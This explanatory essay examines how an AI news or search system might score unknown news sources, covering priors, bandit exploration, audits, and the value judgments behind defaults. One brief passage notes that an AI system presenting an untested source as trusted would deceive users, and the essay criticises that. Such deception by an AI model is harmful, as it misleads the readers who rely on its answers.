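Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for comparing medical treatments, uses chance instead of a bonus. The system draws a random number from each source's Beta distribution and picks the source with the highest number. Between the two sources that score 0.80, it picks the one with the short record 58% of the time. The new outlet's chance of being picked over the established one changes with each check.

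| New outlet's record | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it |
|---|---|
| Nothing checked | 10% |
| 1 correct | 20% |
| 5 correct | 48% |
| 1 wrong | 1% |

After an early error, the new outlet would still get about one trial in every 89 comparisons, so it could recover, though slowly.

If a system tests an unknown source by showing it to readers, those readers are exposed to its errors. If new sites are right 70% of the time on average, as in the earlier example of content farms, using them 10,000 times in place of the established outlet would give readers about 2,000 more false claims. Later readers and honest newcomers would benefit from the test results, but not the people who were misled during the test, for example about the date of a hospital closure.

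Vellodi (2026) reports in *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* that Che and Hörner found that sending buyers to lower-rated products can help a market discover good ones, and that their scheme involves false recommendations. An AI system that presented an untested source as a trusted one would deceive its users.

Using the same rules to choose which claims to check is safer. The new outlet would then get a tenth of the checks when it competes with the established outlet, and optimism would cost the operator money without exposing readers to more errors. When the new outlet is the only source on a council decision, the system could also show its report with a clear label.

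### Paying for a first record

*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) explains why a market may not fund the first checks on unknown workers. An employer who hires an inexperienced worker learns how good that worker is, but if the evaluation is public, most of its value goes to the worker and to later employers. The first employer still bears the risk, so too few employers hire inexperienced workers.

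Pallais tested this by hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and giving them public evaluations, some detailed and some brief. Being hired and receiving a more detailed evaluation both substantially improved workers' later employment. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the experiment's cost.

Like the first employer, an AI company that checks an unknown newspaper does work that its rivals could use if it published the verdicts. Several companies could instead share the cost of auditing randomly chosen newcomers and publish every claim with its verdict. Detail would probably matter here too, since a record showing that the new outlet is accurate on council votes and untested on medicine is more useful than an overall score of 0.89.

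An outlet that knew about an audit could behave well until the audit ended. Checkers can avoid this by drawing claims from articles published before anyone announced the audit. The wider result may not carry over either, because it came from a market where workers wanted jobs and employers were looking for workers. A search system may have little use for another report on a story that ten outlets already cover. The new outlet should still gain more than most, because few others cover its district.

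A newcomer can also make testing easier by offering work that is easy to check. Harbaugh, Lee and Park (2024), in *From Cold-Start to Warm Reception*, followed 789 lawyers on a South Korean website that sells legal consultations. The lawyers waited an average of 8.5 months for a first client. Those who had publicly answered questions from potential clients waited about a month and a half less, but only if they were good lawyers, as measured by their later ratings. The benefit went to those without prestigious degrees or office addresses. The lawyers chose whether to answer, so some of the difference may reflect how eager they were for online work.

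The new outlet could similarly publish the council minutes and land records behind its stories. This helps a checker who doesn't know the district, and it takes an honest reporter little effort. The system should still choose which claims to check, because a publisher would pick the ones it had got right.

### Limiting what an established record adds

Established sources can also crowd out newcomers by accumulating too much evidence. In Vellodi's model, firms pay to enter a market without knowing their own quality. Prices are fixed, each firm can serve a limited number of customers, and buyers use ratings to choose. If the review website counts every review, customers go to the highest-rated firms, which then collect most of the new reviews.

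The firms want the reverse. A firm with a low rating needs reviews quickly, because a few good ones could bring it customers. A firm that already sells all it can can only lose from another review. Vellodi (2018), an earlier version that also lets firms close, predicts that some good firms will leave the market too soon.

A form of tenure is the best rule for buyers among those that ignore some share of a firm's reviews depending on its rating. The website counts every review until a firm reaches a certain rating and none after that. Some bad firms get tenure by luck and keep it. If the threshold is a 90% chance of being good, one tenured firm in ten is bad. Buyers are still better off overall, because the promise of tenure attracts enough new firms to serve more buyers.

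Vellodi's result depends on fixed prices and limited capacity. When prices can adjust, counting every review is best. A news site can serve almost any number of readers, so the main benefit in the model largely disappears. The model also assumes that a firm's quality never changes, but a newspaper's quality can change when it gets a new owner. The company that turns struggling news sites into content mills would get each site's tenure when it bought the domain.

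Under tenure, buyers who use the ratings visit only tenured firms. Newcomers get all their reviews from the few customers who ignore ratings and choose at random. These customers' visits work like random audits, and without them no new firm could earn tenure.

A milder version keeps checking established sources but moves some of their checks to new ones. If checkers had used 35 of the established outlet's 200 checks on the new outlet, the standard deviation of the established outlet's score would have risen from 0.021 to 0.024, and the new outlet's would have fallen from 0.29 to 0.05. Hiding part of the established outlet's history would help much less. If only 50 of its checks counted, at the same accuracy, its score would fall from 0.90 to 0.88, and the new outlet's would stay at 0.50.

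### Telling the truth until trusted

Making a good record easier to earn also makes it easier to fake. Johnen and Ng's *Harvesting Ratings* models a newcomer competing with an established seller over two periods. The newcomer knows whether its product is good, but buyers don't. Buyers rate value for money, and later customers can't see what earlier ones paid. A newcomer with a bad product can therefore sell it very cheaply, collect a good rating and then raise the price.

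The more often bad newcomers use early discounts to earn good ratings, the less buyers can learn from a good rating. Beyond a certain point, buyers stop trusting even newcomers with good ratings, and good sellers no longer enter. Making it easier to leave a rating can worsen the problem by rewarding these discounts. Johnen and Ng cite an experiment in which paying eBay buyers $1 to leave a rating reduced negative ratings by 22%.

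A website can build trust by publishing true but trivial facts, such as football results, which at least gives readers correct information at first. With a = b = 1, a site that passes 35 checks scores 0.97. It can then publish 35 false claims, all of them checked, before a 36th takes its score below 0.5. If checkers examine one claim in ten, it can publish about 360 false claims. The strategy may be even cheaper than in a shop, because a discount costs the seller money, while anyone can copy football results.

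Johnen and Ng suggest showing what each rater paid, or giving less weight to ratings from buyers who got a discount. A news scoring system could similarly give less weight to claims that are easy to get right. If each trivial claim counted as a tenth of a check, the site's 35 trivial claims would give it a score of 0.82, and its fourth serious falsehood would take it below 0.5. But the same weighting would reduce the new outlet's audit of 35 claims to only eight checks if 30 of them were routine facts. Someone would also have to decide which claims were trivial, and a vote count that is unimportant to a foreign reader may matter a great deal to people in the district.

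### Letting old evidence fade

Fading limits how much trust a source can build up, without anyone rating the importance of its claims. With Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor set at 0.9, the system multiplies all of a source's earlier results by 0.9 whenever it adds a new one. The old results therefore never count for more than ten checks, however long the record. The score of the site with 35 trivial truths would then fall below 0.5 after seven checked falsehoods instead of 36.

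This makes honest sources' scores lower and less stable. An outlet that is right nine times in ten would average about 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.06, even after thousands of checks. The same applies to the established outlet, so the new one could match its score after a few dozen checks.

Whether fading out old information is worthwhile depends on how much sources change. Vellodi contrasts the tenure result with work by Hörner and Lambert, in which a firm's effort affects its quality and the best rating phases out old information to encourage current effort. If quality is fixed, old reviews are as informative as new ones, and discarding them only adds noise. Erasing a record completely can also discourage improvement. Johnen and Ng cite Leyden's study of Apple's App Store, which found that developers released more upgrades after Apple stopped resetting an app's average rating with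 each update. A news system might therefore reset a score when a site is sold, but not when it hires a new editor or changes its design.

Fading old results by date instead of by number of checks would be risky for the new outlet. Suppose results lose half their weight each year. If the outlet passed its audit with 32 correct claims out of 35 and nobody checked it again, its score would fall from 0.89 to 0.65 in five years, even though its reporting had not changed. With eight random checks a year, the score would eventually stay between about 0.82 and 0.86.

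## Whether choosing a default brings back the designer's judgment

Audits, ranges and forgetting factors all weaken the effect of the default, but each has settings that someone must choose. A critic can therefore argue that a scoring rule never removed the designer's judgment in the first place:

1. The system must treat an unknown source in some way before it has any evidence about that source.
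2. The evidence does not determine which way is right.
3. The choice has lasting effects on which sources the system trusts.
4. Someone's judgment therefore shapes who is trusted.

When a procedure requires a choice that neither the procedure nor the evidence settles, the designer has discretion over that choice. Anyone who thinks the rule involves no such discretion has to reject one of the first three steps of the argument.

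### Could a system avoid choosing?

The first step is the hardest to reject, because leaving unknown sources out is also a way of treating them. A more sophisticated way to avoid choosing a default is to start with every possible level of trust at once, as some philosophers do when they represent ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

Suppose the prior has a strength of 2 and its level could be anything from 0 to 1. An unknown source's score is the whole range from 0 to 1. After nine correct claims and one error, the range narrows to between 0.75 and 0.92. The designer has avoided choosing a level but has still chosen a strength. With a strength of 10, the range after the same ten claims would be 0.45 to 0.95, and with no limit on the strength, it would never narrow. The system also still needs a rule for whether to show a source whose range includes the threshold.

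### Do starting points wash out?

Statisticians often respond to the third step by arguing that enough evidence makes the starting point irrelevant. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) acknowledges that Bayesian reasoning leaves the choice of prior largely open, and answers this with merging-of-opinions theorems, which guarantee agreement under stated conditions.

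In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on how observers with different priors come to agree. Two such observers watch the same endless series of results. If the first gives some chance to everything the second considers possible, the second assigns probability 1 to their forecasts eventually agreeing.

An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, works through an example with a biased coin. A sceptic starts from Beta(1, 8) and expects heads 11% of the time, while an optimist starts from Beta(8, 1) and expects heads 89% of the time. After they have both seen *n* flips, their forecasts for the next one differ by

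7 / (n + 9)

The gap between the two observers' forecasts for the next flip shrinks from 0.78 to 0.37 after ten flips, 0.06 after 100 and 0.01 after 600. They take longer to agree about the whole future. In the simulation, their probabilities for some events still differed by as much as 0.23 after 600 flips. A system that ranks sources by score needs only the forecast for the next claim, so convergence is fairly quick for this purpose.

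However, the theorem requires people's opinions to be compatible from the start, according to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014). A designer who gives zero probability to an unknown source being right more than half the time will keep that belief whatever the source publishes.

Shared evidence can even move people's estimates further apart. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with two polling experts in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. One expert gives a party a 42% chance of winning an election and the other gives it 58%. After both learn who won the primaries, their estimates move to 33% and 67%. Neither has made a mistake. They disagree about which candidates are strong, so the same news lowers one expert's estimate and raises the other's.

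The same can happen with fact-checks. Suppose two systems each give an exiled newspaper's story a 50% chance of being true, and then a government's fact-checking office marks it as false. The first system assumes that the office marks 80% of false stories and 20% of true ones as false, so it lowers the chance to 20%. The second assumes that the office mostly attacks accurate criticism, marking 60% of the newspaper's true stories and 30% of its false ones as false, so it raises the chance to 67%. More verdicts from this office won't make the two systems agree unless they also learn how reliable the office is.

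### When the evidence stops

A bigger problem for the convergence argument is that a source the system has shut out produces no more evidence. Suppose two companies use the lock-out model, and each checks only what it shows. One starts new sources at Beta(1, 1) and the other at Beta(3, 1). The new outlet's first claim is wrong. Its score at the first company falls to 0.33 and stays there. At the second, it falls to 0.60, the company keeps checking, and the score will probably approach 0.90.

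Both companies updated correctly, but Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply because they no longer see the same results. If the second company published its verdicts and the first used them, their scores would converge.

Research on bandit problems shows that this kind of failure is common. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic case, in which a "greedy" chooser tries two options once each and then always picks the one with the better average. If the better option fails its only trial and the worse one succeeds, the chooser never tries the better one again. With outlets that are right 90% and 60% of the time, the chance of this is 6%.

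A longer trial would make that accident rarer, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that permanent failures remain a real possibility even when choosers start with more data. They model customers who read all earlier reviews of two products, pick one and leave a review.

Pessimistic customers, who mark down uncertain products, fail about as often as those who go by the plain average. Optimism helps, even if only a small fraction of customers are optimists, because everyone else can read their reviews.

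*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) extends the analysis to problems where results for one option are informative about others. A greedy chooser can still get stuck on an inferior "decoy" if early results make the other options look worse and the decoy then performs in line with its true quality, because its results don't reveal the mistake. An adequate but unremarkable newspaper could keep its place in the same way.

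If a gambler values early winnings more than later ones, the best strategy may stop testing the machines and abandon the better one for good. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that this happens only when later winnings count for less. An operator who cares mostly about this year's readers therefore has less reason to test unknown sources than one who gives equal weight to readers ten years from now, and facts about the sources can't determine which operator is right.

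Whether a default has lasting effects depends on the rest of the system. With eight random checks a year, the expected gap between the new outlet's scores under Beta(1, 1) and Beta(8, 2) shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.02 by the end of the first year. Without random checks, the gap can last for as long as the outlet exists. Even a temporary gap can harm an outlet that runs out of money during its first year.

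### Starting from ignorance

A designer who rejects the second step has to show that some default is correct. One proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them.

A starting probability based on indifference depends on how the designer divides the possibilities. If the designer considers only whether a claim is true or false, its probability is one half. If the designer counts one right answer and ten wrong ones, it is one in eleven. Dong and colleagues treat all possible answers as equally likely before looking at any sites. They assume ten wrong answers in their worked example and 100 in one of the methods they test, where the starting probability is therefore one in 101. They chose 100 because it had performed best in earlier experiments, so they didn't rely on indifference alone.

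One in eleven would also be an odd default for a news outlet, because it is the accuracy of random guessing, and a reporter who attended the council meeting isn't guessing.

Applying the principle to accuracy itself leads to a similar problem. Suppose a designer knows only that a source is right between 50% and 90% of the time. Equivalently, it publishes between one and nine correct claims per error, or between 1/9 and one error per correct claim. Spreading the probability evenly over each of these ranges gives middle values that correspond to different accuracies.

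| What the designer treats as evenly spread | Middle value | Accuracy at that value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correct claims per error | 5 | 0.83 |
| Errors per correct claim | 5/9 | 0.64 |

The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that gives consistent results on any scale, and the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior comes from it. This avoids the contradiction, but a designer still has to decide that consistency across scales matters more than, say, what people already know about websites.

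### Learning the default from other sources

A more promising way to reject the second step is to estimate the default from data on other sources, as a designer following Hume would. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. Efron and Morris (1977) illustrated a closely related method with the batting averages of 18 baseball players. Pulling each player's average towards the group's average gives better predictions overall than using each player's own average alone.

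The guarantee covers the total error across the group, not the error for each member. Suppose new sites average 0.65, the prior has a strength of 10, and a new outlet with a true accuracy of 0.90 gets nine of its first ten checked claims right. Its score is 0.78. The method makes this score less accurate in order to make scores more accurate on average. The outlet's editors did not agree to this, although the improvement in the average may well justify it.

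The designer must also choose the group, which is the reference class problem again. Statisticians have no general solution. In *Rejoinder*, Efron (2008) discusses which cases to analyse together and says that one of his own papers "attacks this problem without conquering it". *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) calls the problem long neglected and is dedicated to its fiftieth anniversary.

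Even with complete data, the designer would have to choose what to count. In the earlier example where half of all new sites are content farms, the average new site has an accuracy of 0.70. But if each farm operator owns 40 sites and each honest publisher owns one, the average new publisher has an accuracy of 0.89. In this case, 0.70 is the better estimate if the system can't tell who owns a site, because it encounters sites.

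The designer's list returns through the default most clearly when a company learns that default from outlets that NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check has already rated. Their verdicts on particular outlets then shape the score of every newcomer. The company can avoid this by drawing unknown sources at random and checking their claims.

A good audit could therefore settle much of the disagreement about where to set the default. Two designers who saw the same random sample of new sites would have little reason to choose defaults as far apart as 0.35 and 0.80. But they could still disagree about what the system should do with a source that has the default score.

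### How bad is each mistake?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain and they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. He wrote that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be far worse.

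*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to a contest to predict people's life outcomes with machine learning. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict may deprive people of useful help, while the opposite mistake may waste public money on programs that don't work. Deciding how much to worry about each mistake involves values.

The lock-out model quantifies the same trade-off for new sources. The designer chooses the starting margin *d*, how far a source's errors can outnumber its correct claims before the system stops showing it. If good sources are right 80% of the time and bad ones 40%, then by the earlier formulas the system permanently loses a good source with probability 0.25^(d + 1) and shows readers an average of 3(d + 1) false claims from a bad source before dropping it.

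Suppose losing one good source is as bad as showing readers *c* false claims. With 1,000 new sources, half of them good, raising the margin from 0 to 1 saves about 94 good sources but shows readers 1,500 more false claims, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is more than 16. If only a tenth of the sources are good, the same change saves about 19 good sources and shows 2,700 more false claims, so *c* must be more than 144.

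In general, if *g* is the share of new sources that are good, raising the margin from *d* to d + 1 pays when

c > 4^(d + 2) × (1 − g) / g

| Change | Pays if half are good and *c* exceeds | Pays if a tenth are good and *c* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Show new sources at all, with a margin of 0 | 4 | 36 |
| Raise the margin from 0 to 1 | 16 | 144 |
| Raise it from 1 to 2 | 64 | 576 |
| Raise it from 2 to 3 | 256 | 2,304 |

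The best margin depends on a fact, *g* (how many new sources are good), and a value judgment, *c* (how many false claims a good source is worth). An audit can measure *g* but not *c*.

A designer who never thinks about *c* still acts as if it had some value. Starting every source at Beta(1, 1) gives a margin of 0. If half of new sources are good, that margin is the best choice only when *c* is between 4 and 16; if a tenth are good, *c* must be between 36 and 144. Rudner warned that scientists who make such decisions without noticing leave part of their method "scientifically out of control".

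The table also shows that each further step in the margin requires a *c* four times as large, so two designers whose values of *c* differ by less than a factor of four will choose margins at most one step apart. They could disagree considerably about the harm of false news and still build similar systems.

The calculation also separates the best estimate of a source's accuracy from the best way to treat the source. If a tenth of new sources are good, their average accuracy is 0.44. A system that used this as the default and showed only sources above 0.5 would never show a newcomer. But if *c* is 50, giving newcomers a chance is worthwhile even though most are bad.

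### Can the system just report probabilities?

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. In his example, a test gives some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor needs that probability to be higher to inoculate children than a vet does to inoculate monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide.

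Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability already accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admits that the objection is among the most serious for his view.

Jeffrey's proposal is partly practical for source scoring. A shared auditing service could publish each outlet's record and the resulting range without deciding whom to trust. Each AI company would then choose its own threshold, perhaps a strict one for medical answers and a lenient one for council news. But a company that writes a single answer from four sources still has to include the new outlet or leave it out. Separating the estimate from the decision shows who makes that value judgment but doesn't remove the need for it.

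### Judging outlets and judging errors

The argument's conclusion covers both judgments about particular outlets, such as giving Newsmax a low score, and judgments about how bad different errors are, such as deciding that losing a good source is as bad as 50 false claims. A designer who makes the second kind of judgment may not know which outlets will benefit.

The second kind is easier to defend because people can debate the cost of errors without first agreeing on which newspapers are honest. The decision also applies to the designer, whose favourite new outlet gets the same default as everyone else's. It passes Yudkowsky's test reasonably well too, since people with opposing politics could advise one another to weigh both kinds of mistake and apply the result to all sources alike.

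But a designer can often predict whom a general setting will hurt. Suppose a country has 100 established outlets, of which 60 support the government and 40 oppose it. Another 50 have just opened, and 40 of these oppose the government. If a system shows all the outlets, 53% of those shown oppose the government. If its default shuts out newcomers, the share falls to 40%. An official who wanted to weaken the opposition could choose that default without naming any outlet.

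The problem remains even when the designer's motives are innocent, because the people harmed by an error usually aren't the ones who set the default. A designer who reads only large English-language newspapers may barely notice the loss of the new outlet, while its readers would lose their only report on the regional hospital. Using one value of *c* for every source would also give this loss the same weight as the loss of an eleventh site with the same football results.

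A rule can allow for such differences without judging particular outlets, for example by raising *c* when few other sources cover a subject. Critics can test a designer's motives by asking whether the designer would keep the same setting if most of the newcomers supported the other side. Judgments about errors are therefore easier to defend than judgments about outlets, but only if the people affected by the setting can find out what it is and challenge it.

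### Preparing for the worst case

A designer might try to avoid estimating *g* by choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, which statisticians call the minimax rule. In the lock-out example, the worst case is either that all new sources are good or that all are bad. With a margin of *d*, the loss per source is c × 0.25^(d + 1) if all are good and 3(d + 1) if all are bad. The minimax margin makes the larger of these two losses as small as possible.

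If *c* is 16, the best margin is 0, with a worst loss of 4. If *c* is 200, the best margin is 2, with a worst loss of 9. The designer no longer needs to know how many sources are good but still needs *c*.

Minimax rules for estimating accuracy have the same limitation. In *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015), a study of estimating how common a gene is, the prior depends on how the statistician measures error. For *N* checked claims, ordinary squared error leads to Beta(√N/2, √N/2), so a designer who planned 100 checks would start from Beta(5, 5). A measure that counts errors more heavily when the true rate is near 0 or 1 leads to Beta(1, 1).

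*An analytic example of latent information prior* (2014) arrives at the prior Beta(1/3, 1/3) for predicting a second result from a single one. This prior's worst-case loss is 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the Jeffreys prior and 0.41 for the flat prior. After one correct claim, a source would score 0.80 under the Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior and 0.67 under the flat one.

A minimax rule also relies on a prior, at least implicitly. *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances* (2016) explains that such a rule gives the same answers as Bayesian updating from the "least favorable prior", the one that maximizes the expected loss. Jeffrey objects that people who use such rules act as if nature had looked up what they most wanted to avoid and arranged the world accordingly.

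His objection is weaker for news than for vaccines, because fabricators study a system's rules for weaknesses. A designer has reason to prepare for the worst from them, but not from honest newcomers, who aren't trying to defeat the system.

### Publishing the settings

Rudner thought that scientists could become more objective by being precise about their value judgments. A company could publish its default, its threshold and the value of *c* used to set them. Researchers could then calculate how many accurate newcomers the system would exclude, and the new outlet's editors could see what record they would need.

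Publishing the rule also helps people who want to cheat. In the lock-out model with a margin of 0, a publisher who knows that the system checks every claim in order can follow each true claim with a false one. The margin then alternates between 1 and 0, so the source stays in the system forever even though half of its claims are false. If checkers pick claims at random, the publisher can't control the order of the verdicts, and the system will eventually drop the source. The company can therefore publish the rule as long as it keeps secret which claims it will check next.

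### Letting users decide

Following Jeffrey, a company could let users choose how cautious to be about unproven sources. Someone reading about a drug could ask for sources with long records, while someone following a land dispute could accept new ones. Li and colleagues go further with a method that scores each source's truthfulness, completeness and bias separately for each user, based on which claims matter to that user.

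User choice could also reduce lock-out. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, a few optimists can gather evidence for everyone. If one user in 20 accepted new sources, and 1,000 users a month asked questions that a new outlet could help answer, about 50 could see its work. Its claims would then come up for checking, and the verdicts would affect its score for cautious users too. Unlike unsuspecting readers in an experiment, these 50 users would have agreed to the risk.

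Many people would probably never change the setting, so the company's default would still determine what they saw. Some users might also want to choose sources by politics instead of evidence. A company can let people choose how much uncertainty to accept without letting them change the verdicts.

### Asking a public panel

A panel of citizens, perhaps chosen by lot, could set *c* in the company's place. Its members wouldn't need to understand Beta distributions. An organiser could ask them how many extra false claims they would accept to keep one accurate local newspaper, and statisticians could calculate the margin from their answers and an audit of new sites.

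Someone would also have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose five members answer 5, 10, 30, 80 and 400. The median is 30 and the average is 105. If a tenth of new sources are good, a system that used the median would never show newcomers, because 30 is below 36, while one that used the average would show them with a margin of 0.

Who sits on the panel also matters. A panel in the United States might set the default for newspapers in languages that none of its members can read, and an exiled newspaper's readers may be unable to take part safely. So a panel isn't neutral, but it can give reasons for its choice and revise it when people object, and its members don't earn money from the system.

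### What a uniform public rule still achieves

None of these methods removes the designer's judgment completely, but a uniform rule requires far fewer judgments. The maintainer of a list decides separately about thousands of outlets, and each decision can reflect a friendship, a grudge or a political preference. With a rule, the designer chooses a few settings, such as the default, the threshold and the number of audits, and these apply to friends and opponents alike.

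The rule also makes the designer's influence easier to measure. Anyone with the published verdicts can recalculate the scores with another default and see which ones change. For example, changing the default from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(8, 2) would raise the new outlet's score by 0.30 and leave the established outlet's the same. The new outlet's editors can cite that difference when they ask for an audit.

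A public rule also lets a rejected outlet make a more useful complaint. Its editors can show that a checker misread the council minutes, or that the default excludes too many accurate newspapers, whereas with a list they have to change the maintainer's opinion of them. Any correction to the default would apply to every other newcomer too.
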